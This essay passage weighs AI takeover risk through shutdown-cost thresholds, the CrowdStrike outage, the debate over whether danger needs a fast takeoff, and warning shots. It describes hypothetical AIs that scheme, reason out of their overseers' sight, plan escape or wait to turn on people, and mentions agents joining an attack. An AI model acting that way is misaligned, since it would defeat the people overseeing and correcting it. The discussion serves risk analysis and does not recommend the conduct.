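If the feared harm is $1 trillion and a shutdown costs $1 billion, a one in a thousand chance of the harm is enough to justify the shutdown. If the shutdown costs $200 billion, the chance has to be 20%. A system raises this threshold by being useful, whatever its goals are. Whoever orders the shutdown is also sure to bear its cost, in order to prevent an uncertain harm that would be spread over everybody.

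The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the harm caused by losing a shared system for a few days. CrowdStrike's security program has deep access to the Windows computers it protects. That morning the company sent out an update that made the program try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

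CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but it took six days to get about 97% of the affected systems working again, and ten days to reach about 99%. Delta Air Lines cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike reported that it still kept about 97% of its subscription business, measured by value, in the quarter that ended in October.

The outage is a better guide to our dependence on computers than to how AI might fail. A crashed computer does nothing, but a misbehaving AI system would keep acting and might look normal. CrowdStrike quickly found the cause and wanted to fix it, the faulty file could not resist deletion, and staff could still repair the machines by hand. In other ways, the comparison makes AI look too dangerous. The outage came without notice, while people could prepare for a planned shutdown of AI systems and carry it out in stages. Computers running Apple's or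 Linux software kept working, so having different systems limited the damage.

Dependence could become much deeper than this. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, an online discussion of Christiano's scenarios, compares giving up advanced AI in such a world to a more extreme version of living as the Amish do today, which hardly anyone now considers. Chan and colleagues point out that people who take less part in AI research may also lose the expertise they would need to find and fix problems in it. Keeping people in practice and maintaining older equipment would make a shutdown less disruptive, but a company that did this would pay for it every year, and its competitors might not.

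### Does the danger require a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humanity, with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Much of their argument rests on the claim that people get only one chance, because engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure with a superintelligence.

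Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, objects that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, developers will see weaker systems go wrong and can learn from them, so people would have "more than one shot at the goal". She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent years there.

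*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the letters stand for the book's title) replies that the danger does not depend on speed. In the book's story, the AI can't improve itself much until people have already lost power. The book also mentions a version in which thousands of superhuman AIs around the world wait until they could successfully turn on people. The reply compares the situation to an asteroid noticed late. Space agencies' extensive knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but if there is time for only one attempt, they cannot recover from a failure.

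In the discussion that followed, Collier accepted that she had overstated how much the book relies on an intelligence explosion, but she still thought its story needed a radical break between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the story, a system called Sable thinks for sixteen hours one night, starts reasoning in a way its overseers can't read, and finds a plan to escape. A defender answered that earlier models in the story had already had similar thoughts, and that real training runs often combine several new methods at once. Collier also doubted that every hostile superintelligence could take over, because success would depend on how people and other AI systems responded, and on slow work such as biological experiments.

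The phrase "one chance" combines two claims. One is that there will be a first time when AI could take over if it tried, and that a failure then would be permanent. This does not require a fast takeoff. A reply to *A non-review* describes a gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill the observers, which remains even if it is crossed slowly. Anyone who accepts that AI will one day be able to take over should accept this claim.

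The second claim is that nothing people learn beforehand will be good enough. Whether that is true depends heavily on the speed of progress. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt because earlier missions had rehearsed nearly every other part of the flight. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly favourable review by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, argues similarly that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers may have worked for years with powerful AI and seen it do harmful things they did not intend. Shlegeris thinks the book hardly discusses this possibility and so does not justify its certainty, although he agrees that the risk is serious.

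Unlike the Moon during a landing, a scheming AI would have a reason to change its behaviour when it could win, so the comparison with Apollo fails in that respect. Slow progress gives researchers more systems to study, but that helps with this problem only if some of those systems have the same fault and reveal it. Collier is right that gradual progress alone does not support the book's conclusion that extinction is nearly certain, but her critics are right that the danger itself does not need a sudden jump.

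Some critics reject the idea of a decisive first time. They expect AI systems to take over more and more of the world's decisions through ordinary business and politics, with no single system that has to be right. That would remove the problem of having only one chance, but it would also bring the world close to the situation Kulveit and his co-authors describe. It is therefore reassuring only if people can still change direction along the way.

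### Variety, warnings and correction

One reason to expect that they can is that AI systems differ, and different systems need not fail together. Even among the closely related agents in the Hugging Face incident, about 500 did not join the attack. But differences help only if they affect whatever causes the failure. A few companies make most of the leading models, using similar methods and much of the same public text, and one faulty update can reach every copy of a model at once. Variety also raises the chance that at least one system fails. If five different systems each have an independent 2% chance of failing badly in a year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. That added risk is worth taking if the other four can contain the damage, but not if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

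Small failures may give warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that uneven AI abilities and a seemingly slower takeoff make the older view, that the first clear evidence would come too late, look weaker. In *A non-review*, the main author expects failures to grow in size for years before AI could threaten everybody. He thinks systems that still fail at other tasks are unlikely to hide their intentions completely. If disaster came, it would more likely be after people had missed many chances to prevent it. The incidents of 2026 fit this expectation, and they led developers to pause some of their work. But he concedes that if AI models were deeply built into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction.

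Yudkowsky and Soares expect less from warnings. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement, any clear disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI than the kind the two writers fear. People might then fix the weaker kind and feel safe. Another part, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, adds that a warning is useless to people who don't know what to do about it. Its example is the *Titan* submersible. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang, and sensors on the hull recorded a lasting change. The company kept diving, and the hull imploded the next June, killing all five people inside. But the company could have stopped diving, so this is more a case of ignoring a warning than of not knowing what to do about it.

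Correcting course between failures requires somebody who understands the warning, has the authority to act and is in a position to use it. The means of correction must also keep working. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with the Viking 1 lander, which worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers could not reach it, but they could change its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent new instructions to help its ageing battery. The instructions overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointed at Earth, and the engineers never regained contact.
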